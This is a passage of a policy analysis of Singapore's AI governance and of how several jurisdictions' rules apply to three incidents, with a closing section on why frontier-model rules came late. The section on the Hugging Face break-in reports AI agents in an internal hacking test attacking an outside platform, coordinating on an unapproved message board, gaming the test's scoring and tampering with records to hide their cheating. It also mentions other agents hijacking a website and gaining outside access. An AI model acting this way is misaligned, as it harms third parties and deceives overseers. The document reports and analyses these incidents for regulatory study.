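Singapore has no general AI law. Like Japan before its November 2026 outline, it leaves most questions about AI to sector regulators and offers everyone else voluntary guidance. It has also built free software for companies to test their own systems. Its financial regulator gives banks unusually detailed instructions. In 2026 ministers began to ask more of frontier developers but have not yet turned those requests into law.

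### Guidance for any company

Singapore's privacy regulator and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, published the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework asks companies to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair. It applies to companies of any size, in any industry, using any AI technology.

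Its most practical part helps a company decide how closely people should supervise a system, based on how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. An online shop can let software recommend shoes without supervision because a bad recommendation does little harm. A hospital would probably want a doctor to make the diagnosis, with the software only advising. In cases between these, a person can watch the system and take over when necessary, much as a driver can ignore a navigation app. The strength of the underlying model matters only as far as it changes the likelihood or severity of harm.

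A separate framework for generative AI, published in May 2024, was the first to address model developers at length. Its nine subjects include training data, security, incident reporting and research into making models behave as people intend. It recommends that developers disclose basic facts about their models in a standard form, like a food label. It also states that governments will need more information about advanced models with implications for national security, and it leaves room for thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. Officials knew the frontier option well by then, because Singapore had attended the Bletchley summit and both the United States and the EU had chosen thresholds.

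The version for AI agents came out in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do, such as which files it may change and which payments it may make. It also advises them to name the people responsible for the agent and choose which of its actions need human approval. The framework warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so an approval step may achieve little if a tired employee has to approve many requests a day.

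### AI Verify and the testing of applications

Singapore launched AI Verify, its testing toolkit, as a pilot in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. The toolkit combines software tests with a checklist of company procedures. A bank testing a loan-scoring model can measure whether its errors fall more heavily on one group, see which facts about an applicant affect the score most, and check whether small changes to the data disrupt the results. Software cannot measure things like whether someone at the bank is accountable for the model, so the bank documents what it does about them.

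AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, so a company can get a poor result and still launch its product. In China, a company with a new public chatbot has to satisfy the CAC first. AI Verify is therefore more useful to a company that wants to find its own mistakes or convince a customer than to a regulator that wants to stop a careless company.

The first version of AI Verify could test models that work with tables or images, but not large language models. In 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot, which runs language models through benchmarks and helps testers try to provoke harmful answers. The AI Verify Foundation, whose founding members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, now maintains the open-source software. Large developers have had a role in Singapore's testing tools since 2023, though the tools have so far imposed no duties.

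A pilot scheme in 2025 paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms to test finished applications, not just the models inside them, because the surrounding software also affects the results. A language model that does very well on a medical exam may still produce a dangerous summary of a patient's history if the hospital's software gives it only half the records. The hospital's filters can also catch many of a weak model's mistakes.

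Singapore has its own reasons to examine general-purpose models. In late 2024 IMDA organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, including Anthropic's Claude. American developers test most thoroughly in English, so a country with four official languages can reasonably want to check their work. But this concern applies to any widely used model, whether or not it is at the frontier.

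### Medical software and election deepfakes

Health regulation is stricter because medical devices already need approval. Software that marks possible tumours on a scan counts as a device, and its supplier must normally register it with the Health Sciences Authority before selling it. In 2021 the health ministry, the authority and the public health system's technology agency added voluntary guidelines on AI in healthcare. They advise developers on design and testing, and hospitals on introducing and monitoring tools. As in Japan, the regulator examines the finished device, not the general model inside it.

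Parliament has passed narrow laws where it saw a specific harm. In October 2024 it banned online election advertising that uses fake images, audio or video to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if some members of the public would reasonably believe it. The ban runs from the formal start of an election until the polls close, and first applied in the general election of May 2025.

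Officials can order people to take such material down. A social media company that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million, while an individual faces a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in prison or both. The law treats a clip from the newest video model and a skilful manual edit alike. It places no duties on the model's developer, which is sensible for a rule that covers a few weeks of campaigning. It would work poorly against fraudsters who use the same model all year, and Singapore relies on its criminal and online safety laws to deal with them.

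### The financial regulator's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* recounts their history. Under these principles, a bank should not systematically disadvantage a group of people through automated decisions unless it can justify doing so. It should hold those decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones, and give customers a way to ask for a review. It is also responsible for models it obtains from outside. MAS adopted that last principle four years before ChatGPT, so the later debate about frontier developers did not influence it.

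MAS then reviewed how banks identify and list their AI models, judge the risks, test new models and monitor them in use. The review, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), has about seven pages on generative AI but only one on AI from third parties, which became one of the main subjects of MAS's later guidelines. MAS drew on the review for the draft guidelines it published in November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Digital Policy Alert records that a group of 24 financial and other companies working with MAS added a practical handbook in March 2026.

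MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to oversee AI with clear lines of responsibility, manage its risks from development to retirement, control risks from third-party AI, and scale their efforts to the level of risk. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, from older scoring formulas to AI agents.

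MAS gave institutions more time than the 12 months it had first proposed. Under the final text, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls, staff and technology by 7 October 2028. A bank should therefore know what AI it has, and how risky each use is, a year before it must have all the controls in place. The order makes sense, but some banks may run risky systems with weak controls in the meantime.

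The finance industry's main complaint was that the draft covered too many low-impact tools. ASIFMA (2026), an association of banks and other financial companies in Asia, raised this objection but broadly supported the draft. MAS kept the wide scope. The requirement to match effort to risk partly addresses the complaint, but banks must still identify harmless tools before deciding that they need no further action.

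### A lending model under the guidelines

A bank preparing for October 2027 might start with the software that approves or rejects small personal loans. The process details below come from the November 2025 draft, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes it.

The bank's first job is to make an inventory of its uses of AI. The entry for the lending software would sensibly cover what it decides, which data it uses, who is responsible for it and where it came from. Compiling the inventory can be difficult because large banks often have hundreds of models, and a department may not notice that an update has added AI to a product it had already bought.

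The bank then rates each use by its impact if something goes wrong, its complexity, and the bank's reliance on it, which depends on how much the system does without human supervision. Here is how a bank might rate the lending software and two uses of a language model bought from a frontier developer.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple formula approves or rejects small personal loans | High, since customers may be refused credit unfairly | Low | High, since nobody reviews most decisions |
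| The language model summarises a company's accounts for a loan officer | Medium, since a missed debt could lead to a bad loan | High | Medium, since the officer decides but may not reread the accounts |
| The language model drafts invitations to staff events | Low | High | Low |

The simple formula probably needs the most attention, although it could run on a twenty-year-old computer. The language model receives a different rating for each of its two jobs. A compute threshold would instead select the language model in both cases and leave out the formula. The bank's method is clearly better for protecting borrowers, but it doesn't show whether the language model can also help someone break into the bank.

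MAS wanted banks to consider risk both before and after applying controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the draft. This stops a bank from calling a formula low-risk because it has good safeguards and then neglecting them. MAS also wanted banks to define what they mean by a fair outcome.

Fairness is hard to define. The bank could test the formula on 1,000 past borrowers under 30 and 1,000 older ones. If 900 in each group repaid, and the formula would have rejected 180 of those younger borrowers and 90 of the older ones, it wrongly rejects younger people twice as often (20% against 10%). This may be because it penalises people who have changed jobs recently. Under FEAT, the bank then has to decide whether it can justify using that fact. If it relaxes the formula for younger people, it will reject fewer good customers but probably accept more who default. The test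 is also incomplete, because the bank has no repayment records for people it turned away.

The bank should then put controls in place. It should use data that represent its applicants, test the formula as thoroughly as the risk requires, and give the staff who oversee it enough knowledge and authority to intervene. It should be able to explain a decision in as much detail as the risk requires, which is presumably a lot for a refused loan. It should also keep good enough records for an auditor to understand how the bank built the system and, if possible, reproduce the results.

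### When the model comes from a frontier developer

Some of these controls are hard to apply to the language model that summarises accounts. The bank did not choose the training data and cannot inspect the model's parameters. If it uses the model through the developer's API, an update may change the summaries and make old results harder to reproduce. The bank can ask for a fixed version, but the developer will eventually withdraw it.

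The draft told institutions to consider how open a supplier is about its handling of the main risks. Relying on a supplier did not reduce an institution's responsibility, and the final guidelines keep this rule. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the rule covers AI that other companies develop, operate or provide.

If the developer refuses to answer the bank's questions, the bank can test the model itself, restrict it to safer tasks or buy another one. The guidelines do not entitle the bank to an answer, because they apply to financial institutions and not to their suppliers. In the EU, the AI Act requires the developer to give customers certain information about the model. A large Singaporean bank may obtain much the same information by contract, because it is a valuable customer. A small payments company has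 less bargaining power, even though MAS expects it to take responsibility for the same model.

This arrangement puts some pressure on developers. If every bank asks the same questions before buying, a developer that wants to sell to banks has good reason to prepare the answers. But the banks will ask about errors, privacy and reliability in their own business, and they have little reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

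### What force the guidelines have

MAS issues legally binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Failing to follow a guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when assessing a bank's risk, and a bank with a worse assessment can expect closer supervision. Hogan Lovells thinks the AI guidelines make MAS more likely to examine AI in its regular inspections.

MAS's wider powers give banks a strong reason to cooperate. In 2023, after repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS raised the extra capital that DBS had to hold to about S$1.6 billion. It later barred the bank from buying new businesses for six months. Those failures had nothing to do with AI, but a bank that ignored serious weaknesses in its lending software would risk action by the same supervisor. Banks are therefore much less free to ignore voluntary guidance than a software company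 that only receives the Model AI Governance Framework.

Binding rules on technology also apply whether or not AI is involved. If a failure severely disrupts a bank's services, the bank must tell MAS within an hour of discovering it and explain the cause within 14 days. If an AI agent brought down a bank's payment system, the bank would have to report it, even if the fault lay in a model made in California. This rule does not require the model's developer to report anything.

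### The 2026 requests to frontier developers

By mid-2026, MAS was concerned with how frontier models might harm banks as well as how banks used them. In July it formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore to deal with cyber and technology risks from frontier models (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). That month it was also working with the industry on safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). It plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

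The taskforce deals with a danger that the inventory cannot reveal, since a criminal may attack a bank with a model the bank has never bought. The bank can strengthen its defences, but it would benefit greatly from a few weeks' warning that a new model is much better at finding security holes.

The government asked frontier companies to provide this kind of early warning, but they face no penalty for declining and may warn other countries before Singapore. A company could give the US government early access under its June 2026 order, while Singaporean banks learn about the model only on the day of its release.

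Ministers also spoke of stronger safeguards for high-risk uses and of safety rules like those in aviation. The two ideas would lead to different laws. Safeguards for high-risk uses would extend what Singapore already does in medicine and finance. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, require airlines and manufacturers to report certain safety problems, and investigate accidents. Similar rules for AI would apply to developers, and if they covered only the most capable models, they would be close to a frontier licence.

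The prime minister's proposal for reporting AI incidents would supply one part of such a system. Reports are most useful when they cover near misses as well as disasters, and when somebody can connect a fault at a bank with the same fault at a hospital. Singapore's sector rules are not designed to make that connection, since the bank reports to MAS and the hospital to the health authorities. A reporting duty limited to companies that use AI would still miss problems that a developer discovers in its own laboratory.

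None of these statements imposes a legal duty on a frontier developer. Singapore's agreement with Microsoft commits only Microsoft, which relies partly on models from other developers, and those developers have made no promise to Singapore. Developers must obey ordinary Singaporean law on matters such as personal data, but that law does not require them to test their models for dangerous abilities or report the results.

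The government was cautious in October. On the day MAS issued its guidelines, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that existing guidelines covered the risks of AI agents and that it was reviewing the safeguards. The minister, Josephine Teo, calls for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach" in Elysia Tan (2026), *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Government agencies had received no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking their systems. This is a fair reason not to rush, although Australia did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government portals in June.

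### Why a buyer of models might want rules made elsewhere

Singapore has about six million people and buys most of its advanced AI from abroad. Its best-known local language model, SEA-LION, focuses on Southeast Asian languages, and recent versions build on open models from Google and Alibaba. If a threshold of 10^25 training operations applied only to Singaporean developers, it would probably cover none of them. Singapore has not adopted such a threshold, as it might have done if it had imported a frontier-model framing.

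The government could instead apply a threshold to foreign models sold in Singapore. Like Japan, it would have to enforce the rule against foreign companies that could withdraw their products, and they would lose even less by leaving Singapore's smaller market. The country also wants technology companies to open offices there. MAS doesn't have these difficulties with banks, because they need its licence to operate.

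Aviation shows the power and the limits of a country that buys its technology from abroad. Singapore suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, after two crashes abroad and a day before the American regulator grounded the aircraft. It could act quickly because it controls its own airspace. But only Boeing could redesign the aircraft, and the American regulator had to approve the changes before Singapore allowed flights again in 2021. A buyer has even less power over AI. Singapore could tell its banks to stop using a dangerous model, but this would not stop criminals in another country from using it to attack them.

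A small state therefore has good reason to regulate users at home and to want large states to regulate developers. It also has reason to help write the rules for developers, since they will affect it. Singapore has some experience of this. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations based much of its 2024 guide to AI governance on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, and in the same year Singapore and Rwanda published an AI "playbook" for small states. Through both documents, Singapore shared guidance for companies that use AI, and neither had much to do with the frontier framing.

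On frontier risk, Singapore has acted more as a host. In April 2025 it held a conference on AI safety for more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides technical research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. The last group includes ways to monitor a model and shut it down if it misbehaves. The document notes that rival aircraft makers share safety information, and suggests that AI developers and governments could do the same where sharing gives no one an advantage.

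The group that planned it included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Also involved was Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Zhang and Bengio had already signed the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines, and Tegmark's institute had lobbied for the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

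Singapore's interest in frontier safety thus owes much to an international circle of researchers and companies. Singapore also had its own motive for hosting them, because it trades with both the United States and China and benefits when they cooperate, and few other places could bring their scientists together so easily. The Consensus contains research priorities, which developers are free to ignore, so it is easier to agree on than a treaty. Chinese and American participants could support better methods for testing models without deciding which government would see the results.

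## Three incidents run through each regime

The rules of the EU, China, Japan, Singapore and California are hard to compare provision by provision, because they regulate different companies for different reasons. It is easier to apply them all to the same facts, so this section uses three cases, one real and two invented.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates advanced models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents used the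 board and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. A shorter post with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the legal outcome depends on the fact that the main model was, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

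In the second case, a bank trains a small model on its records of past loans and lets it approve or reject applications. The model rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from other groups, although nobody at the bank intended this.

In the third incident, a popular chatbot makes a realistic video of a candidate falsely confessing to taking bribes. The user who asked for the video posts it a few days before an election. The chatbot's model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

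The bank, the voters and the chatbot's users are assumed to be in the territory whose rules apply, and OpenAI is assumed to sell other products there. OpenAI does not serve China, so a Chinese laboratory replaces it in the China entries. Each table entry gives the party with a duty, when the duty applies and the sanction. "Probably" marks an entry that depends on interpretation, and the other entries follow from the wording of the rules. The EU figures are maximum fines, in euros or as a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

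| Rules | Break-in during an internal test | Biased loan model | Fake video of a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 2021 | Nobody | The bank, before use; €30 million or 6% | The user, on publication, unless acting privately; €20 million or 4% |
| EU Act | Probably nobody for the prototype; OpenAI for any model already on sale, before and after harm; €15 million or 3% | The bank, before use, once the high-risk rules apply; €15 million or 3% | The chatbot's provider must mark the video and a professional user must disclose that it is fake; €15 million or 3% |
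| China's filing rules | Nobody | Probably nobody | The provider, before launch and for each video; order to correct or suspend the service |
| Japan's 2025 Act | OpenAI must cooperate with an inquiry afterwards, probably only if people in Japan suffered harm; no penalty | The bank must cooperate with an inquiry afterwards; no penalty | The provider must cooperate with an inquiry afterwards; no penalty |
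| Japan's 2026 outline (not yet law) | Probably nobody for the prototype | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| Singapore's financial guidelines | Nobody | The bank, before and during use; closer supervision | Nobody, unless a financial company runs the chatbot |
| California's SB 53 | Probably OpenAI, which must manage internal risks beforehand; up to $1 million per violation. No incident report, according to state officials | Nobody | Nobody, as far as the video is concerned |

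Of the rules without a frontier category, only Japan's 2025 Act could apply to the break-in, and it provides only for an inquiry afterwards. The others apply only to a listed use, a public service or a financial institution, and the prototype involved none of these. The frontier rules in SB 53 and the Japanese outline don't cover the loan model, however many borrowers it harms, or the fake video, however many voters see it. The EU Act is the only text with a possible fine in every column, because legislators added rules for models and kept the rules for uses. Even the frontier rules deal with the break-in less well than their purpose would suggest.

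### The break-in: release, internal use and harm

The EU Act imposes duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the market. This means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market. OpenAI's prototype fits this exception almost word for word. On the wording alone, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to test the prototype, secure it or report what it did.

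Two interpretations could get around this. The first is that if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, and 5% of a large attack counts as involvement. The second relies on a recital suggesting that purely internal use falls outside the rules only if it does not affect people's rights. If the agents reached personal data on Hugging Face's servers, a regulator could argue that the use did affect people's rights. This second argument is weaker because a recital can guide interpretation but cannot create a duty.

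Specialists disagree about whether the Act required the serious incident report that OpenAI filed. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that it may not have. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The incident also had to be serious. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but stolen test answers would not. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be. It adds that OpenAI filed no formal report on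 another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. The more specific Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report and gives companies five days to file a first report.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so a fine for what happened in July looks doubtful, though one for refusing to answer in October would be much easier to defend.

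California's SB 53 covers internal use, so it does not have the same gap. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI did not follow its framework, California could seek a penalty. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

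The text in AGORA lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The incident was arguably reportable under the fourth kind. Some agents tampered with records to hide their cheating, although Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive, so the exception for tests may not help the company. The last condition is the hardest, because an official would have to decide whether a break-in that injured nobody materially increased the likelihood of an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion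 in damage. The statute does not explain how to judge this, and a less cautious official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. Wiener has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. The METR and Redwood investigators, by contrast, needed OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked.

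*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The company wanted the law to cover conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it might not cover a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. An attacker can take over a site without reading anything confidential. Ziosi lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to arrange.

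Japan's outline also leaves unclear whether internal use is covered, because its duties apply to companies that provide a service. The government would designate companies rather than individual models, so it could argue that a designated company must control its prototypes too. The narrower reading, that the duties cover only the AI in the service, fits the outline better.

Ordinary law can fill part of this gap. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the company's practices were a public nuisance and that its safety claims misled people (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to change those practices and take the profits from them, which could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 penalty. Fifteen states have demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania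 Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and they did not need a frontier-model law to do so.

Computer-crime law fits less well. The main American statute generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to connect the agents' actions to a person's intent, whereas a civil claim can be based on carelessness.

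### The loan model: what counts as AI and who uses it

The loan model is too small to meet any compute threshold, and SB 53 would not cover it however large its effect on borrowers. If it wrongly refused 100,000 people loans of $20,000 each, they would go without $2 billion in credit, twice the act's figure for catastrophic damage. But under the act's text, a refused loan is not damage to property, and only harm involving a frontier model counts.

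The European texts list assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The 2021 draft exempted small companies that built such a system for their own use, but few banks are that small. Because the bank both built and used the model, it would have a provider's duties as well as a user's.

The definition of AI became slightly narrower between the draft and the final Act. The draft expressly included statistical methods, while the Act requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A recital excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The bank's model probably qualifies because it learned from past loans, but a points system written by a loan officer probably does not, even if it rejects the same applicants.

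Timing could matter more. The omnibus proposal would postpone the high-risk duties, and a model already in use when those duties begin is exempt until the bank significantly changes its design. A bank therefore has a reason to leave an old, unfair model alone. Once the rules apply, a rejected applicant can complain to the authorities and demand an explanation from the bank, which the 2021 draft did not allow.

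Singapore's guidelines would cover the model whether it was old or new, learned from data or written by hand, provided the bank counts it as AI. The EU Act normally has a bank's financial supervisor enforce the rules on its lending software, so similar officials would ask similar questions in both places. The European supervisor could fine the bank under the AI rules, whereas MAS would have to use its general powers over banks.

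China's filing rules depend on whether a company offers an online service that selects or generates information for users. A bank that uses a model to decide on its own loans probably does not, although an app that ranks loan offers from several lenders might. The chatbot tests for discrimination do not apply to lending software. China's privacy law is more useful here because it requires automated decisions to be fair and lets people demand an explanation when such a decision greatly affects them.

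Discrimination law may protect the applicants anyway, but not equally everywhere. US federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, though lawyers dispute how far it covers a model that disadvantages a group unintentionally. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in services, including unintentional discrimination that lacks a good justification. Japan has no general statute against discrimination, and its rule for credit card companies does not cover ordinary bank loans. So an inquiry under the 2025 Act may matter more to a rejected borrower in Japan than the Act's lack of penalties suggests.

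### The fake video: users, providers and the public

SB 53 does not cover the loan model because the model does not meet the law's trigger. The chatbot's model does meet it, so its developer must publish a report on the model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions. But the law does not cover the fake video, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include damage to a candidate's reputation or to an election. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^23 would bring in many more developers but still leave the video uncovered.

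The Japanese outline has a similar limit. It would probably not cover a chatbot that makes a video at a user's request, even if a riot followed the video's spread, because the chatbot is behaving as expected and is not helping with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Under the EU's 2021 draft, whether the video needed a label would have depended on who requested it. The draft placed the disclosure duty on the "user", a term that excluded people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A campaign manager would have had to label the video, but a private citizen with a million followers might not have. The final Act keeps this exception for people who use a system, but it also requires the provider to mark generated video in a form that software can detect, so the mark should be there whoever requested the video. The omnibus proposal would give providers of systems already on sale until February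 2027 to comply with the marking requirement.

The Act also lists systems intended to influence an election as high-risk, but the provider of a general chatbot does not intend it for that use. One fake video probably doesn't amount to a systemic risk that the model's developer would have to assess, although the same weakness in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might.

China has the most extensive controls for this case, including the filing before launch and the labels that platforms must check. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not protect voters abroad. Within China, such strict controls also give a provider that fears suspension good reason to block an accurate or satirical video of an official along with the false one.

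Election law sometimes provides a more direct remedy. Singapore's ban on fake candidate videos would apply if the clip counted as online election advertising, and Japan's election law punishes false statements meant to stop a candidate from winning. A candidate in California has less protection, because a federal judge blocked the state's main laws against election deepfakes. The candidate could still sue the user for defamation, but a court probably would not decide the case before the vote.

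## Why the frontier layer came later: four explanations tested

The EU, China, Japan and Singapore all began with AI rules that did not single out the most capable models, and turned to those models later. The EU had binding duties for their developers by 2024, and Japan outlined some in November 2026, while China and Singapore have relied mostly on guidance, research and requests. There are four plausible explanations for the delay, and each can be tested against the record.

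| Explanation | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Capable models created dangers that use-based rules could not reach | Governments adopt frontier duties before such dangers appear, or see the dangers and add no duties |
| Supply | Developers and safety organisations gave officials the framing | Developers oppose the framing, or the same advisers get different results in different years |
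| Copying | Governments followed one another, partly to keep their rules compatible | Governments act together but in unrelated ways, or know the foreign rules and ignore them |
| Domestic fit | Legal tradition, industry and regulators decided what each state could adopt | A government breaks with its tradition, or changes course while its institutions stay the same |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A government has to decide whether to act, when to act and what rules to write, and an explanation may account well for one of those decisions and poorly for the others.

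### Need

Need best explains the events of 2026. In June the United States invited developers to give it early access to frontier models, and the Japanese government proposed closer cooperation with developers against cyberattacks. In July Singapore's financial regulator formed a taskforce with the banks. All three governments were worried about models that could find and exploit security holes, but their measures had little in common, which suggests they were responding to the same danger more than following a common template.

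The EU's top tier is harder to explain by need. Negotiators were already discussing it in October 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models above the threshold they later chose and no frontier model had caused a disaster, so they were acting on a forecast. European lawyers had independently found a gap in 2021, but it concerned responsibility for widely reused models, and duties on every supplier would have addressed it. If need drove frontier rules, we would also expect a government with a strong domestic developer to be keener on them, but the French government became less keen once it had Mistral.

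China and Singapore show that a government can recognise the danger without creating a legal duty. Singapore may lack the means to impose one, since the developers are abroad. The Chinese government has ample power over Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it must have had other reasons to hold back, perhaps including a wish not to slow them down.

The need for frontier rules is real. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials had nothing to enforce, because the existing rules covered only listed uses, public chatbots and banks. But legislators can leave a gap like this open for years, and its size does not explain why some governments close it and others don't.

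### Supply

Outsiders can change how officials see a problem without paying them. The economist Willem Buiter used the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who absorb the outlook of the industry they oversee "as if by osmosis". Kwak (2014), a law professor, develops a similar idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* to explain why American regulators relaxed so many banking rules before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Some regulators may have hoped for jobs in banking, but many could honestly believe that free financial markets served the public, since famous economists told them so.

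Kwak describes three mechanisms. Regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they meet often (relationships). Even arbitrary status has an effect. In one experiment, some players received a "star" for supposedly doing well in a trivia quiz, though the stars were close to random. Other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game.

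These influences should matter most when an issue is complex and an agency has few people to examine it. Frontier AI in 2023 met both conditions. They can also work for groups outside industry. Critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, of being too close to environmental campaigners. A minister may have much the same reasons to defer to a prize-winning scientist who warns of catastrophe as to a famous chief executive.

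The theory is nearly impossible to prove in a particular case. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning they have more causes than are needed to explain them. An official who repeats a developer's argument may have absorbed it through social contact or may have checked it and found it sound.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers. Four interviews were with people at European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose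 models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Seven interviewees mentioned the status of executives and technical experts, which is one of Kwak's mechanisms. None thought that regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had with banks.

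Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest, so a company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule has not captured it. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and one dismissed the idea because a billion-dollar training run is already a barrier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, similarly observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

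*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of news coverage, had similar findings. It sorted methods of influence into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires restraint. Neither study measures how often the influence worked. Wei and colleagues also had a small, non-random sample, and because they showed people a list, their counts may partly reflect which items sounded familiar.

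These findings count against the explanation that companies persuaded governments to adopt the frontier-model framing. Three of the interviewees said that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses instead of direct rules for general-purpose systems. The Commission's 2021 draft already took that approach, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google defended a similar one in 2022. If their lobbying had been decisive then, the EU would probably have no rules for models.

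Developers have had more influence on what frontier rules contain. One interviewee thought companies had in effect set the agenda for regulation with their own policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. California now requires large developers to publish a broadly similar framework. The unsuccessful Japanese proposal of February 2024 took its seven duties from the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

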